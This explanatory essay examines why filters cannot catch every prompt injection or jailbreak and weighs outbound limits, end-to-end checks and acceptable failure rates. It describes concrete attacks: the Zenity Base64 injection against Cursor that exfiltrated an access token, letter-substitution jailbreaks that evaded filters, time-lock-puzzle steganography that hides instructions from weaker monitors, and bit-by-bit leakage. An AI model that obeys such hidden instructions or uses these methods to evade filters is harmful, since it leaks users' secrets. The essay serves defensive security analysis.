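An attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, shows how many forms of text a model can interpret. Willison describes how the security company Zenity sent a customer support message that software copied into a programmer's task list. The message contained instructions in Base64, disguised as part of an error report. When the programmer asked Cursor to look at the task, the model decoded the instructions and, at least some of the time, found an access token in the code and sent it out. Models often refuse to steal access keys, so Zenity called the token an "apple" and described its first characters. Even a filter that decoded the message would have found no mention of a key or password.

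The premise is too strong as stated. Only 0.1% of single attacks in Gray Swan's collection worked on Claude Fable 5.1, although the model could presumably read nearly all of them. It is more accurate to say that the model *may* act on any text it can interpret, and that training can make the probability very small.

The argument still holds with this weaker premise, because a complete filter must catch every text that would succeed. Training reduces the number of such texts and so leaves the filter fewer to catch, but those that remain may be the hardest to recognise. In Anthropic's coding tests with the stronger attacker, 81% of the attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 also got past the probes.

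### Does a weaker filter always miss something?

Developers usually make a filter smaller and faster than the model it protects, since the filter has to read everything the model reads. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this difference. Jaiden Fairoze of the University of California, Berkeley, and his collaborators replaced each letter of a forbidden request with another and told the model how to reverse the change. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok couldn't decode the request, so they let it through, and the models decoded and answered it.

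A filter could learn to recognise that code, but a proof published a few months earlier concerns every possible weaker filter. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, hide the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve but only after a set amount of computation. The puzzle-maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a starting number r. The solution is

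r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after squaring r t times in succession and dividing by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to do the squarings one after another. The puzzle-maker can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation much shorter.

For example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 55. Squaring r ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time, gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The puzzle-maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 4 × 10 = 40 and gets a remainder of 24. Then 2^24 divided by 55 leaves 16, the same solution. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger t.

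The attack on the filter then takes four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits.
2. The attacker has a language model write an innocent prompt. Such a model picks its words partly at random, and the attacker uses the bits from step 1 as the random numbers. If the next word could equally well be "morning" or "evening", a 0 selects one and a 1 selects the other.
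3. The filter sees a prompt that looks like any other innocent prompt. It would have to solve the puzzle to find the instruction, and it doesn't have time.
4. The target model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

The theorem covers any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts. For each such source, there is an attacker and a model such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from the innocent ones.

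The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Decades of experience suggest that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes, but nobody has proved this. A quantum computer could break puzzles based on repeated squaring, but newer puzzles rest on a different problem that may resist quantum attack. Ball and colleagues also prove the result for much stronger filters, on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but in those versions the model has to cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

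The larger gap between the proof and practice is the model in step 4, which checks its prompts for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. Their theorem shows that no method of building weaker filters can work for every possible model, but it doesn't show that a filter for ChatGPT or Copilot must fail. They reply that weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Fairoze's letter-swapping attack also supports their case, because it worked on ordinary models without a time-lock puzzle.

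*LLM Censorship* had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier using Rice's theorem. Text can describe a computer program, and by this theorem no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being harmful. The result is related to Cohen's proof about viruses. It assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly cover real inputs of limited length, but checking what an arbitrary program will do is still difficult in practice.

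The paper's other proof does cover texts of limited length, but it concerns a model's output. Suppose a filter that judges meaning permits one text and forbids another. Some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, so a recipient who knows the code could recover the forbidden text. A filter that has to block any text that could carry a forbidden meaning in some code therefore has to block every text. The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code. An attacker who doesn't know the forbidden text in advance would also rarely find a code that turns it into a natural-looking permitted text.

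Attackers can avoid that difficulty by asking for one bit at a time. If a filter permits only two replies, the model can use one for 0 and the other for 1, and reveal any secret over many requests. ZombieAgent used the same method, with 36 addresses for each position instead of two replies.

One defence is to restrict the model to a short list of approved templates. An email assistant might summarise a message only as "[sender] requests a meeting on [date]" or in one of a few other forms, while separate software fills in the details. This is an allowlist of whole outputs, and the developer can check each template in advance, but the assistant can't say anything the templates don't cover. If an attacker can see which of 16 templates the model chose, each choice also reveals four bits of information.

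*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) analyses defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Its simplest result is that if such a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it must also leave unchanged some prompts exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The paper acknowledges that this is harmless if the model's behaviour at the boundary is benign. Its stronger result, that a whole region of unsafe prompts survives the defence, holds only if the model's behaviour worsens steeply near the boundary.

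These proofs all concern filters that work from outside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that such filters miss the most informative evidence, which is what happens inside the model as it reads. Anthropic's probes use that evidence, so the proofs don't apply to them directly. But the probes still made errors in Anthropic's tests, so access to the model's internals doesn't make a filter complete either.

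### Can a filter as strong as the model be deceived?

A filter built from an equally capable language model could decode whatever the protected model can decode, but it also has to read the attacker's text. Willison titled one essay in his series *Prompt injection* "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI". Ball and colleagues add that if a filter is as capable as an untrusted model, the developer could use the filter for the work instead, but would still have to make sure it was trustworthy.

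That objection is weaker for prompt injection, where the developer may trust the model but not the email. The same model can filter the email and act on it in separate sessions. The filtering session has no tools and can only output yes or no, so fooling it only gets the email through to the agent, which the attacker must then fool as well.

This narrower task helped in Microsoft's contest, where the language-model judge caught 96.5% of second-round attacks. But the judge could still be beaten, as about a third of the teams had shown in the first round. Zhan and colleagues similarly optimised a single text to fool both a detector and an agent.

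Even a filter that nobody could deceive would make mistakes if it saw only the email, because the same words can be a routine request at one company and an attack at another. If the filter gives the same answer for the same text, it must either block the request or let the attack through. This argument doesn't depend on cryptography or a contrived model, so it is a stronger reason to doubt inbound filters than either proof.

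Knowing the user's request removes some of these cases, mainly when the request is narrow. Anthropic's auto mode goes beyond an inbound filter by checking the agent's proposed actions as well as the text the agent reads, which gives it useful context. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in 110 test environments.

A filter therefore can't catch every attack, at least when it sees only the incoming text. A filter that misses some attacks can still be useful. In many of the tests, filters stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

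### The end-to-end argument

Designers of computer networks faced a similar question about where to put error checks. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argued that some functions can be performed completely only with knowledge held by the applications at each end of a connection, though the network between them can help.

Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can lose or change part of the file, but so can the disk, the memory or the copying program at either end. Even a perfectly reliable network prevents only some of these errors. The program at the receiving end therefore has to read the copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file), and compare it with the original's. If the checksums differ, the programs repeat the transfer.

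Programmers at MIT relied on a network that checked data on each trip between gateways, the computers that linked its parts. The network did not protect data while it was stored inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. These errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

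Checks inside the network are still worthwhile because they reduce the number of retries. If a network loses one message in 100, a file sent as 100 messages arrives intact 37% of the time (0.99^100). A file of 500 messages arrives intact less than 1% of the time, so the sender would have to restart more than 100 times on average. A modest improvement in the network therefore prevents many retries, but the network doesn't have to be perfect because the final check catches any remaining losses. An inbound filter can help in a similar way if something behind it catches the attacks it misses.

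For prompt injection, the missing knowledge is what the user wanted.

| Place in the system | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound filter | The text of a message | Usually the user's request, and whether the message is truthful |
| Model | The request and the message | A reliable way to keep them apart |
| Check on actions | The proposed action, and sometimes the request and the source of the data | Wishes the user hasn't stated |
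| Outbound filter | The address or message about to leave | Whether the user wanted it sent |
| User | What they wanted | What the agent has read and is about to do, unless the software shows it |

The user knows what they want done, but asking them to approve every action doesn't work well. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. CaMeL bases its check on what the user wants by planning from their request alone, but this fails when the request doesn't contain enough information to make a plan.

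The comparison with file copying is limited because the checksum protects against accidents, whereas an attacker who controlled the receiving program could make it report a bad copy as correct. Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* notes that Clark returned to the argument in 2000, when the internet had many users who might not act in others' interests. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* makes trust a criterion for deciding where to put a function. In an AI agent, the model is both the endpoint and the part that the attacker deceives, so the final check can't depend on the model alone.

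Saltzer and colleagues thought applications should encrypt their own messages, because only the application can keep a message protected all the way. But they also saw a use for a network that automatically encrypts everything, to stop a misbehaving program from deliberately leaking information. Such a network enforces a rule about what may leave, regardless of what the user wanted. An outbound limit on an agent works similarly. The end-to-end argument therefore counts against relying on an inbound filter to judge the user's intentions, but not against an outbound rule that applies whatever those intentions are.

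### How much failure is acceptable

Willison and OpenAI agree that current methods don't stop every injection, but they judge that failure by different standards. Willison says that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. He is also suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks.

In September 2025 Willison criticised an article in *The Economist* that recommended building AI systems the way Victorian engineers built bridges. Those engineers couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron, so they used more of it than they expected to need. He considers this the wrong approach to security. Extra iron works because the load on a bridge isn't aimed at its weakest girder, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest point.

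Willison's standard allows for programmers' mistakes. He writes that if he applies a parameterised query wrongly and someone reports it, he can fix the mistake and be fully protected again. Some of the outbound repairs come close to this standard. Once Anthropic's proxy accepted only the session's own token, an attacker's key stopped working, however persuasive the injection was. Retraining a model against a successful email makes similar emails less likely to work but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

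Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company hopes to keep reducing the real-world risk by finding attacks and responding quickly. It expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

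The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and fraud misleading, because fraud exploits human weaknesses, and people can learn to be more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can address. The article suggests that OpenAI is shifting responsibility to users. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan that finding and fixing attacks doesn't change the underlying problem as long as the limits on what these systems may do remain unclear.

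The criticism has some merit, because an email that deceives one copy of a model may deceive many, whereas one person falling for a scam doesn't make everyone else fall for it. But besides relying on careful users, OpenAI limits what a deceived agent can do, much as companies manage fraud by their own staff and customers.

A public challenge offers some support for OpenAI's optimism. Willison, in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal its secrets. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally good, a true success rate above one in 2,000 would probably have produced at least one success. But at that rate, an attacker who emailed a million similar assistants would succeed about 500 times.

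Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each success does. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 messages to agents that resist 99% of them, and 100 succeed. If each agent can only give a refund of up to $50, the company loses at most $5,000, which it can treat as a business expense. But if each agent can read and send its owner's email, the attacker may get the private correspondence of 100 people, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

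Willison also recommends limiting the damage where he can't rule out an attack, for example by giving coding agents like Antigravity only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. OpenAI sometimes uses a fixed rule instead of a probability, but its check on web addresses meets Willison's standard only for data written into the address.
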